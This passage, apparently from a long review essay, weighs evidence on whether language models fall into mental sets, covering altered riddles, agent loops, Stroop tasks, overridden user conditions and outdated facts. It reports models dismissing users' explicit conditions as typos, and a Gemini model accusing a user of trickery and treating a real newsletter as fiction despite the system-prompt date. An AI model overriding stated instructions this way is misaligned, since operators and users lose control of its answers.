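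*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) has some evidence on newer models, although it didn't use altered cases. It compares each model's diagnoses in the first and third rounds of a case. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 7 of its 8 wrong first diagnoses, GPT-5.2 with reasoning corrected 4 of 8, and Mistral 3 Large corrected 3 of 13. Mistral also abandoned 5 of its 7 correct diagnoses, so it didn't simply keep its first answers. With about 20 cases per model, these numbers are only suggestive, but they don't seem to show that the strongest models are the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis.

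A better test would use original cases that nearly all physicians and models get right. In half of the altered versions, the new finding would make the old diagnosis impossible, and in the other half it would only make it less likely. Physicians would diagnose every case without seeing the expected answer, which would show how often a sensible person keeps the old diagnosis. Researchers could run small and large models from the same family, with reasoning on and off, and compare them only on pairs where every model got the original right. If the larger models still kept the old diagnosis more often on both kinds of change, even with reasoning on, Chen and colleagues would be right. The test should also include models from late 2026, because every model in MedEinst and in the mARC-QA follow-up is from 2025 or earlier.

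## Habits formed by examples within a single prompt

The models in the riddle and medical experiments got their habits from training. A model might also form a new habit from several solved examples in a prompt, or from a long conversation in which one method keeps working, as quickly as people did from Luchins's practice problems. Developers include solved examples because they usually help, so an experiment has to separate that help from any harm.

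### Long sums before short ones

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, from January 2025, used the arithmetic problems from DeCaro's experiment on people. Six of the problems need several steps, and six allow a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. The researchers gave three models the shortcut problems first alone and then after the multi-step ones. The table shows how many of the six shortcut problems each model got right, with and without a request to reason step by step.

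| Model | Alone | After multi-step problems | Alone, step by step | After multi-step problems, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.66 after the long examples, whereas a harmful set should have lowered it or left it unchanged. This isn't good evidence against a set either, because the shortcut problems are critical problems, and a model could score full marks on them by using the long method every time. The examples may have just shown GPT-4o what sort of answer to give, and the change was only two problems.

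The researchers tried to infer the model's method by counting the steps in its answers. Correct answers took one step without step-by-step reasoning and three with it, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of a mental set. But the count was the same whether or not the long examples came first, so it seems to reflect only the request to write out working. A model that writes just "14" may have added all the numbers or cancelled the sevens, and one that writes three lines may have used the first to note the repeated 7.

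The printed answer key also has three mistakes, two in the shortcut problems and one in the multi-step problems. For example, it gives 15 for 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, but the answer is 19. If the researchers scored with this key, a perfect solver would get 4 out of 6 on the shortcut problems and 5 out of 6 on the multi-step problems, which are GPT-4o's best scores. In that case, GPT-4o may have solved every problem when it reasoned step by step, which would leave no room for the examples to help.

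### Red herrings on a quiz show

An older study used the word "Einstellung" in a rather different sense, with puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. In one round of the show, contestants sort a wall of sixteen clues into four groups of four. The walls contain red herrings, clues that seem to belong together but don't. On one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Chelsea, Canal Street and Darlinghurst in a group of gay villages.

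Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, collected 618 of these walls. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to ten solved walls and then a new one to solve. GPT-4 did much worse than the show's contestants, and adding more solved walls didn't help. Both models date from March 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

A red herring is part of the problem itself, not a method learned from earlier problems. Churchill, Marx and Castro could mislead someone who had never seen another wall, much as knowledge from outside the task suggests a wrong answer in Wiley's baseball puzzles. The solved walls were chosen at random and didn't share a single method that would fail on the next wall, so there is little reason to expect ten of them to create a stronger mental set than one.

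### Thirty turns of the same method

The closest thing to a water jar test on models is part of *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about the harm that remembered conversations can do. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write long dialogues from a template. For 350 of the items, the template specifies 30 to 40 exchanges in which only a laborious method works. The last question looks like the earlier ones, but it is a critical problem, which a simple method solves at once and the laborious one would still solve slowly.

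With the full dialogue in context, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score on these items fell from 71% to 44%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 63% to 51%. These are large drops in the direction we would expect from a mental set.

It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the choice of method. The score averages an AI judge's ratings for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency, and Wang and colleagues don't report the four separately for these items. The template requires every earlier reply to include a "Technical Specification Check". A model that found the simple method but added the check, because the conversation seemed to call for it, would probably lose marks for efficiency. Wang and colleagues also don't compare the results with those from an equally long dialogue that used a variety of methods.

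Some of the items are closer to extinction problems. In one number game, the solver has to make 24 from 4, 1, 1 and 1. Ordinary arithmetic can't get past 12, but 4! (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) is 24. Gemini found this solution when the prompt contained no earlier games, but after games solved by ordinary arithmetic, it kept trying ordinary arithmetic. Wang and colleagues call this fixation, though a person who had seen only ordinary arithmetic might reasonably conclude that factorials were against the rules. In a second example, which is harder to excuse, the model was given 0, 2, 2 and 8 and answered that 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 = 24, when it is 32.

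The benchmark's tests of rules that outlast their purpose have better controls. In one dialogue, a production system requires all output in a strict XML template, and the user later asks for a battery voltage as a plain number for a quick local check. The model returns the full template. On a subset of such items, the average score was 92% with no history, 94% with a history without the trap, and 31% with the trap, so the length of the conversation didn't cause the drop. But the user had stated the old rule and never withdrawn it, so the error is partly about which instruction applies.

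### Agents that repeat a failed action

An agent is a model that acts by calling software tools, and before each action it normally reads a record of what it has already done. Agents still often get stuck repeating themselves. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model made the same call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples, and another did so in 28.9%. *DeLoop* (2026) found that such loops persist even with summaries designed to preserve past actions, so missing records can't fully explain them.

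These counts don't show that the record causes the repetition, because a model might reach the same bad idea each time even without the record. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether the record was the cause in six small models. Each model had to make a decision for which one call was always wrong, for example because it left out a required argument. Gumaan compared the probability of that call before and after the record showed it failing. Among four candidate calls, the wrong call's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

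Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the effect of seeing the call from the effect of learning that it had failed. The wording of the call accounted for 83% of the rise. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect.

In a further experiment, one of the models worked freely on 24 tasks. With the ordinary record, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When Gumaan deleted failed attempts from the record, the figure rose to 80%. The model always chose its most likely next word, so the same context produced the same mistake. An agent can therefore repeat itself because it copies the record, or because it has no record of its failures and is given the same context again.

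Both results differ somewhat from what Luchins found. His subjects kept using a formula that had worked, while these models copied a call that had failed every time, and copying text doesn't require a method. The models were also very small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones.

*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports a closer parallel to a mental set, in which agents that search for information persisted with a line of search rather than a piece of text. Agents that could see their own earlier actions tended to open the pages a query returned even when the summaries of the search results already showed that the query was unproductive.

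*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) suggests that people, unlike looping agents, tend to revise their plans after a failure. This overestimates people, since many of Luchins's pupils never solved the extinction problem.

### Card sorting and ink colours

Psychologists have other tests for whether a person can drop one response and adopt another. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and hears only "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning, and continuing to sort by the old rule is the usual sign of rigidity.

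de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave a text version to six open models and a related version to two that can read images. The text models had excellent working memory. They could repeat fifty digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. But across models and instructions, accuracy on card sorting ranged from 12% to 52%, compared with 77% for healthy adults. Many of the scores were close to the one third that a solver would get by picking a rule at random each time.

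However, at most 10% of these models' answers followed the old rule, compared with 12% of people's. Most of the models' errors were of other kinds, and their accuracy didn't climb steadily while a rule stayed in force. They seem never to have learned the rule properly, which they would have to do before they could get stuck in it. The result shows poor flexibility in small and medium-sized models, but it isn't evidence of a mental set.

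de Langis and colleagues also used the flanker task, in which the solver responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, Llama 3.1 8B was right 47% of the time, and a version trained to reason first was right 91% of the time. Reasoning gave the same model no improvement on card sorting. It may help more when everything needed is in one short question than when the solver has to track feedback over a hundred turns.

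The Stroop task tests a much older habit, that of reading words. A person sees colour words in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and has to name the ink. Patel, Wang and Fan gave models images of lists of such words in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2026. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five mismatched words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. TechRadar reports that people stay at around 95%.

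In the controls, the models named the colours of strings of X's almost perfectly, as Patel explained to Dolan (2026) in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. This makes the finding more convincing, because it shows that the models could identify the colours and keep their place in a list. They made errors when given real words, which they went back to reading.

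Patel and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a mechanism that holds a goal in place against a stronger response. Another possibility is that each mistake makes the next more likely, because once a model has read a word instead of naming its colour, that answer is in the context. Mistakes that began at some point in a list and then continued would support this. Models that wrote and ran code tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel considers that a way of avoiding the test, which is fair for a study of attention, but it is fine for a user who only wants the colours.

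In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), all 43 models did worse when a word and its colour disagreed, but 37 of them were about as good at naming the colour as at reading the word. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to ignore the written word lowered their accuracy, possibly because the instruction drew attention to the word.

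The Stroop habit comes from training, as do the learned answers to riddles. It shows that a model can identify its task and still revert to a stronger response, but it doesn't show that a few examples can create such a response.

### A water jar test for models

Nobody seems to have published an adequately controlled version of Luchins's experiment on language models, though it would be cheap to run. The problems should use new numbers, because the originals may be in the training text, and a program should check them for unintended solutions.

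Suppose jars A, B and C hold 26, 57 and 5 units and the target is 21. Both the long formula (57 − 26 − 5 − 5) and the short method (26 − 5) give 21. If B holds 80 instead, the long formula gives 44 and only the short method works. Changing one number thus turns a critical problem into an extinction problem. In people, solving one problem affects the next, but a language model can be given each problem in a fresh context after the same examples, which prevents this.

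Some prompts would contain 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 examples of the long formula, to match Crooks and McNeil's groups. Others would contain equally long sets of jar problems with varied solutions, and some would contain no examples. The model would have to answer with a formula so that a program could identify the method. If the examples produced a set, the model would use the long formula more often on the critical problems, and fail more of the extinction problems, than it would after the varied examples. Half the prompts should ask for the fewest pours, because without that instruction any correct formula would satisfy the prompt, even if a shorter one exists.

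The test should also swap the labels on the jars. If the 57-unit jar becomes A, the 5-unit jar B and the 26-unit jar C, the same method is written A − C − 2B. A model that still writes B − A − 2C is copying text, as Gumaan's agents did. A model that writes A − C − 2B and misses the shorter solution, C − B, has carried over the method itself, which is much closer to what Luchins's pupils did.

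## Stated conditions that models replace with familiar ones

When a riddle has one word changed, the model has to detect the change without being told. A user can also state an unusual condition outright, for example that the rabbits in a breeding puzzle are permanently infertile. A model that still gives the old answer may have overlooked the condition, or it may have processed the condition and overridden it. These are different failures, and an operator whose written rule has no effect would want to know which one happened.

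### Familiar problems with a new condition

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested for this with 164 questions. For the mathematics questions, they took 90 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school pupils, and 130 hard ones from MATH500, a standard collection. A language model proposed five unusual conditions for each problem. A second model and a human reviewer then threw out any version that contradicted itself, had no solution or didn't need a different solution from the original, which left 84 of the 1,100 proposals.

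The other 80 questions are trivial versions of ten classic puzzles. In one, the task is to measure 3 gallons with jugs that hold 3, 5, 4 and 2 gallons, and the solution is to fill the 3-gallon jug.

Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar ones that answer more directly. Four of the models let a user turn reasoning mode on or off, so each can be compared with itself. The table gives the percentage of questions they got right, with the two sets of mathematics problems combined. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the models could write out some steps even with reasoning mode off.

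| Model | Mathematics, reasoning off | Mathematics, reasoning on | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 46 | 30 | 68 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49 | 22 | 65 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 47 | 66 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 | 38 | 73 | 53 |

On the puzzles, reasoning mode lowered the two Qwen3 models' scores by about 30 points each and Claude's by about 20, while Gemini's hardly changed. The 80 puzzles are based on ten ideas, so a model that goes wrong on one idea can miss several questions at once. This makes the drops less certain than if the 80 questions were independent.

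The mathematics scores deserve less weight because some of the answer keys are wrong. One key lists 3 and −1 as the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, but at x = −1 the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined, so 3 is the only solution. A model that checked its work would drop −1 and be marked wrong. Jang and colleagues print six of the mathematics problems, including this one, and two of the others are also faulty. One has a key that gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value when 1/84 is possible, and the other requires a minimum that doesn't exist. If the rest of the set is similar, some of the apparent harm from reasoning may come from models losing marks for careful work.

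More reasoning sometimes helped. When the researchers raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the changed MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% to 38.5%.

### The infertile rabbits

In the original rabbit puzzle, a young pair starts breeding after a month and then produces another pair every month, as do all its descendants. The number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the changed version the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A model without extended reasoning got this right. Jang and colleagues describe how a reasoning model went wrong, which in outline was:

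1. It considered the literal meaning, on which the rabbits never breed.
2. It dismissed that meaning as "trivial".
3. It took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile" instead. **The condition changes here.**
4. It applied the usual Fibonacci growth.

Whether the second step is unreasonable depends on what users usually mean. Few people would want to know how fast infertile rabbits multiply. If ten users misstated the ordinary puzzle this way for every one who meant the question literally, a model that answered the ordinary puzzle would give ten out of eleven users what they wanted. Even then, it would be better for the model to give the literal answer and mention that the user may have meant the ordinary puzzle.

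The model's answer to another puzzle is harder to defend. The puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the well-known exercise of moving discs between pegs. The model took this statement for a typo, though a whole sentence like that is very unlikely to be one, and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

Jang and colleagues sort these failures into three groups. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps reinterpreting a plain condition and may switch between meanings partway through. In "input distrust", it treats the condition as a typo or translation error. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones. The researchers don't report how common each group is, and the rabbit example could fit either of the first two.

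They argue that models often understand the conditions and override them anyway. To test for understanding, they had GPT-4o mini check whether the first 15 paragraphs of a model's working contained a step similar to any step of the correct solution. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B passed this check on 96% of its puzzle attempts, but it reached the right answer in only 38% of the attempts that passed.

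The check is too easy to pass, though. The correct solution to the jug puzzle begins with the statement that a 3-gallon jug is available, so a model that only copied the list of jugs could count as having understood the question.

### Instructions that go against convention

A stated condition can also conflict with a general convention rather than a famous problem. Late in training, developers show a model sample replies that are usually correct, tidy and well laid out. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that call for a different kind of reply. The table shows the eight types of question, with the English scores of the best model, o3 at high effort, and of two versions of Qwen3-235B.

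| What the question calls for | o3 | Qwen3-235B without reasoning | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out that the question is faulty, for example that no option is correct | 57 | 35 | 6 |
| Deliberate flaws, such as typing errors | 88 | 36 | 57 |
| Code without comments | 83 | 85 | 80 |
| Unusual layout, such as advice without lists or paragraph breaks | 68 | 22 | 58 |
| Wrong answers to a set number of easy questions | 79 | 22 | 58 |
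| A simple answer to a question that resembles a standard problem | 71 | 47 | 40 |
| Following only the last of several changing instructions | 85 | 59 | 65 |
| An answer from a passage that contradicts known facts | 82 | 52 | 69 |
| All types | 76 | 40 | 54 |

Qwen3-30B without reasoning had the lowest overall score in English, at 30.4%. The version with reasoning scored 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps because a model can draft a reply, compare it with the instruction and correct it. However, the versions with and without reasoning may also differ in their training.

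Reasoning did the most harm on faulty questions, in both languages and for both sizes of Qwen3. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), the paper's earlier version, gives an example in which a cup full of water weighs 150 grams. After someone pours out two thirds of the water, it weighs 100 grams. Two thirds of the water must therefore weigh 50 grams, so all the water weighs 75 grams and so does the cup, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55 grams. Claude Opus 4, with reasoning on, worked out 75 and noted that the question might be faulty. It then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value", although 55 is closer to 75.

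Training for reasoning may encourage this, because it often rewards a model for reaching an answer that a program can check, and exam questions nearly always have such an answer. The cup question also includes no instruction to object if the options are wrong, so a model that chooses one isn't breaking any instruction.

Some low scores have little to do with habit. When told to put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third, Claude put four in the third. It had accepted the unusual instruction but miscounted. The researchers also marked GPT-OSS-120B wrong for using a numbered list after an instruction to avoid bullet points, although a literal reading of the instruction might allow one.

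Some evidence suggests that the test measures more than general instruction-following. Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth on the original IFEval, which uses ordinary instructions, but much lower on this test. Still, models have different conventions, so *ReFormBench* (2026) first checks how each model formats an answer when no format is requested, then asks for a different one.

Newer models may do somewhat better. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash 80.9% at high effort.

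Reasoning therefore helped with most of Zhang and colleagues' questions but often hurt on Jang and colleagues' puzzles. One possible reason is that a model can easily check a finished draft against a rule about its form, such as a ban on comments. An odd condition changes the problem itself, and long reasoning may give the model more chances to drift into a familiar solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models on ordinary instructions and found that reasoning lowered their accuracy overall, even on simple rules that a program can check, although it sometimes helped with formatting.

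### Three events behind the same wrong answer

A model that ignores a stated condition may never have used it, may have treated it as a mistake, or may have used it at first and dropped it later. The final answer can be the same in all three cases, but the written working should differ.

| What happened | What the working would contain |
|---|---|
| The model never used the condition | The problem restated without the condition, or with the familiar one in its place, and no comment on the difference |
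| The model judged the condition a mistake | The condition, followed by a reason to set it aside |
| The model accepted the condition and later lost it | Steps that depend on the condition, then a step that contradicts it |

o1's reply to the altered Linda problem looks like an unused condition, since it silently restored the classic wording, and what Chen and colleagues call "blindness" in medical cases is similar. The Tower of Hanoi reply is a clear case of a condition judged to be a mistake. Claude's answer about the cup resembles the third event, although what it lost was its own correct result rather than a condition from the user.

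*Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026), a theoretical paper, draws a related distinction between systems that can represent a stated premise without adopting it and systems that adopt the premise but then relapse. It argues that a system can have either problem without the other.

The errors in Jang and colleagues' test probably don't all come from models treating the stated conditions as typos. Telling Qwen3-32B that the questions contained no typos recovered only part of its lost accuracy.

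Jang and colleagues also have some evidence that models drop stated conditions as they reason. They measured the share of paragraphs in each model's reasoning that resembled the solution to the original problem more than the solution to the changed one. When reasoning models got the answer wrong, this share tended to grow as their reasoning went on. Accuracy changed little while the share was below about 40% and dropped sharply above that. But the measure compares wording, so a paragraph that mentions Fibonacci only to rule it out could count as resembling the original solution.

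Models can also fail to follow a stated condition when there is no familiar one to replace it. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models had to follow simple instructions while doing another task, and they complied less often as that task got harder. When the prompt made the instructions stand out, compliance stayed between 90% and 100%. These failures look more like forgetting than a mental set.

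A model can also replace a condition for reasons unrelated to habit. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, attribute errors by reasoning models to problem features that the models made up. The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at what the model substitutes for the user's condition. "Temporarily infertile" turns the problem back into the famous puzzle. Habit is a good explanation if the replacements usually do this, but not if they are just as likely to produce a different problem.

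### How far to trust the working

Each line a model writes enters its context and can affect later lines. If "permanently infertile" appears in the working, the model at least had the condition available at that point. The model may also have processed the condition without writing it down. The working is least reliable as an explanation of why the model dropped a condition.

A model can write a justification for an answer it was already likely to give. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* studied reasoning models that judged solutions, and found that they sometimes noticed something odd in the reasoning but explained it away. When the researchers altered the models' internal representation of the final answer, the verdicts flipped, so the answer was driving the judgment. Similarly, a model that writes that the user made a typo might already have been likely to give the Tower of Hanoi solution.

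Some written steps may have no effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from models' answers to a medical question, and Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still reached the same conclusion. This doesn't prove that the removed steps had no effect, because the remaining ones may have been enough. GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of the questions in one medical set with a single token, leaving no written steps to examine.

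Relying on one sample of a model's working is also risky. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that whether the working began with "Let" or "To" could greatly change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. The working may mention a possible typo in one attempt and not in the next.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a better method, which is to cut the model's reasoning off at set points, give the model only the part before each cut, and measure which answer it favors. For the rabbit problem, the important cut is just before the line that calls the rabbits "temporarily" infertile. If the model already favors Fibonacci growth there, the line probably justifies an answer it had already settled on. If it favors a constant population before the line and Fibonacci growth after it, the line probably changed the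 answer. Researchers could confirm this by changing "temporarily" back to "permanently" and letting the model continue.

A further check would be to delete the condition from the question itself. If the model's answers stay the same over many attempts, the condition had little or no influence on them, even if the working mentions it.

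## Operators' corrections to facts the model has learned

Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and puts the change in its chatbot's system prompt. A customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes, and the chatbot answers 30 days. The customer sends the shoes back on day 20, and the shop must either refuse the refund, despite the chatbot's answer, or give one that its policy no longer allows.

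The 30-day figure could have come from several places. If the shop is a large chain, its old policy may be in the training text. A model probably hasn't learned a small shop's policy, but it may have learned that shops often allow 30 days. The number may also be in an old help page in the context, and it is in the correction itself. A habit from training can explain the mistake only in the first two cases.

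Few published tests have an operator correct a fact that the model learned in training. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has one of the closest designs. An agent starts a task with an earlier version of some information, such as a clause in a return policy, and partway through gets a notice of what has changed and where to read the current version. In a matched condition, it has the final version from the start, so a difference in success would show how much having to replace the old clause hurts performance. But the agent reads the old clause in its context, so the test doesn't involve anything it learned in training.

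In the forum post *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, a developer describes using this small Google model to tidy up speech transcripts. When a speaker mentioned "Claude Sonnet 5", the model changed it to "Sonnet 3.5", and it changed "Opus 4" to "Opus 3". The developer tried three system prompts that forbade this, including one that gave the Sonnet 5 example, and the model complied about one time in three.

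This is one person's account, and that person did not report how many attempts were made. The task also explains part of the failure, because a model cleaning up a transcript has to correct errors, and a version number that never appeared in its training text looks like one.

### Software that has changed

Programming allows much larger tests, because the developers of code libraries often remove functions or change how they work, and models keep writing the old code. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites a finding that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 wrote were deprecated, meaning the library's developers had advised against using them or planned to remove them.

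GPT-3.5 had no correction to follow in that case. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that did get one. They collected 270 updates to popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023, and chose eleven models whose training data ended before then. Each prompt included a note about an update and asked for a short piece of code that used it. For example, one prompt included a note that SciPy has removed its histogram function and that programmers should use NumPy's instead. In a second condition, the prompt also included the full documentation.

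The researchers had GPT-5 mini judge whether the code used the update at all, and then ran the code that did. The table averages the results over the eleven models.

| Kind of update | Number | Used the update, note only | Used the update, note and documentation | Share of that code that ran, note and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed or deprecated | 45 | 59% | 95% | 77% |
| Function changed | 128 | 77% | 87% | 58% |
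| New function | 97 | 88% | 97% | 64% |

The first row most resembles an operator's correction. With only the note, CodeLlama-13B used the recommended replacement for 7 of the 45 functions, and GPT-4o mini did so for 40. The note named the replacement, so missing information can't fully explain the failures, although documentation fixed most of them.

Even with documentation, changed functions had the lowest rates in both columns. The changes are usually small, often to a single setting that the programmer supplies, which makes them a little like altered riddles. An update that calls for a different function may be easier to notice because the name is different.

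Only a minority of the failures were clear returns to the old code. In the best-performing condition, which also asked models to reason and check their work, the code did not properly use the update in 195 of 2,970 attempts. Of these, 32 used only the old function and 24 mixed old and new, which together make up less than 2% of all attempts. For removed functions, 3 of 495 attempts failed.

The true share could be higher, because another 82 failures ignored the update in some other way, and some of these also fell back on familiar code. In one, GPT-4o mini had to use NumPy's new `unique_values` function but called the older `unique` and used the new name only for a variable. The older function still works, so this task resembles a critical problem.

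These small percentages are also uncertain because GPT-5 mini's judgments differed from those of human judges on 8.6% of a sample, which is more than the share of attempts that failed. The models are old, and a current model would probably do better, though the results don't show by how much.

*Experience Rot* (2026) suggests that where a correction appears also matters. Agents first completed a task with an online service, which then changed before their final task. A version number in the tool descriptions and a notice in the task that the service had been updated raised success only to 50%. The agents succeeded 99% of the time when the service's documentation was in the message that set the task, but only 54% to 55% of the time when it was in the system prompt or the tool description. This is a problem for operators because they usually write their corrections in the system prompt.

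In another condition, the system prompt told the agents to check the documentation before writing. They checked it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. This looks a lot like a mental set, since the agents stopped checking once they had an example that worked. But the instruction was also further back in the context by then, which could have weakened its effect. The old usage was in the context too, so the experiment is closer to Luchins's practice problems than to a fact learned in training.

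### Models that dispute the date

Almost every operator has to correct a model about today's date, because its training text ends months before anyone uses it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a model's verb tenses to estimate which year it treats as the present. A model tends to write a past-tense verb after "In 1990 there" and a future-tense verb when the year is far ahead. Across 13 models, the year estimated from these tenses differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

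Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, became known for responses that disputed the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release, and Storyboard18 reports that it kept responding that the year was 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its responses accused him of trickery and stopped disputing the date only after it gained access to live information.

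A model may not accept the current date even when the system prompt states it. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer describes using Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but the model reasoned that this date was in the future and decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario".

However, the blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time on such doubts. In February 2026, for example, a user asked it who led the US Department of War. In its working, the model dismissed the search results as possible "alternate reality or satire", but it correctly named Pete Hegseth in its reply.

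Gemini's reasoning covered the new date at length, but the model didn't accept it as real. This isn't much like a mental set, which makes a chess player overlook the shorter mate.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, traced much of this doubt to a late stage of training. The researchers asked models to summarize 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often the models' reasoning or replies expressed doubt about the year. They then trained copies of a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet learned from sample replies, using the same 10,000 prompts but replies from different models. The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies doubted the date, but the copy trained on replies originally collected for Olmo, an unrelated model, did not. Both copies had the same earlier training, so the training cutoff date alone can't explain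 the difference.

About 7% of the prompts had replies that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's replies for only those prompts was enough to produce the doubt, and replacing only those replies removed it. But leaving those prompts out had almost no effect, so the remaining replies must also have contributed to it. A reader who replied to Google DeepMind also found the behavior in quick tests of Google's smaller Gemma models and, to a similar degree, in Qwen.

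A model may also accept the date and still give an outdated answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests this with a 2025 reform in Vietnam that merged many wards and provinces. When asked about 80 wards that no longer exist separately, eight models gave only the old answer 78% to 100% of the time if the prompt didn't indicate the date. With today's date in the system prompt, the rate was 1% for a Claude Sonnet model but 10% to 86% for the other seven. Moving the sentence with the date into the question lowered the rate for six of the eight, by 14 to 76 percentage points.

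The system prompt did influence the answers, though. On a related set of questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the old answer alone 6% of the time with an ordinary system prompt. This rose to at least 80% when the system prompt set the date to January 1, 2025, before the reform, when the old answer was still right. Opus 5.5 seems to have learned both maps and used the date to choose between them. A shop's new refund policy is a harder case, because the model has learned only the old policy.

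Seven of the smaller models in the study knew nothing of the reform, and even when they were given passages describing the new map, they gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time. For five others that already knew about the reform, the figure was 0% to 5%, so a correction appears to work best on models that already know the new facts.

### Passages that contradict a learned fact

It is often hard to tell whether a correct answer came from the context or from training. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, deleted an example that seemed essential from each of a set of language puzzles, and three leading models often solved the puzzles anyway. Knowledge-conflict experiments avoid this problem by making the two sources disagree. A typical experiment has three steps:

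1. The researchers ask a question without any passage, to find out what the model has learned.
2. They add a statement or passage that gives a different answer, and ask again.
3. They count how often the model gives the new answer, the learned answer or something else.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several experiments, whose results vary widely. Longpre and colleagues' models kept the learned answer 47% of the time when a passage had one name swapped for another. When Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer, models followed them 96% of the time. In a 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen group behind MedEinst), models given 50 to 100 passages per question kept the learned answer less than 3.6% of the time. The amount and quality of the evidence therefore matter a great deal. A single line in a system prompt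 is more like the swapped name than the fluent passage.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) measured several other influences in 31 open models. In their basic prompt, they state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. They used more than 47,000 such country-capital combinations and smaller sets of questions about athletes, books, companies and languages.

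In some models, how well the model knows a fact affects whether it keeps the learned answer. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the learned capital clearly more often for countries that people write about a lot, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not. Larger models tended to keep learned answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.5, partly because small models had learned fewer of them. The smaller Pythia models, for instance, could not say who wrote any book in the set, so they had no learned answers that could conflict with the passage. The persistence rate excludes such cases.

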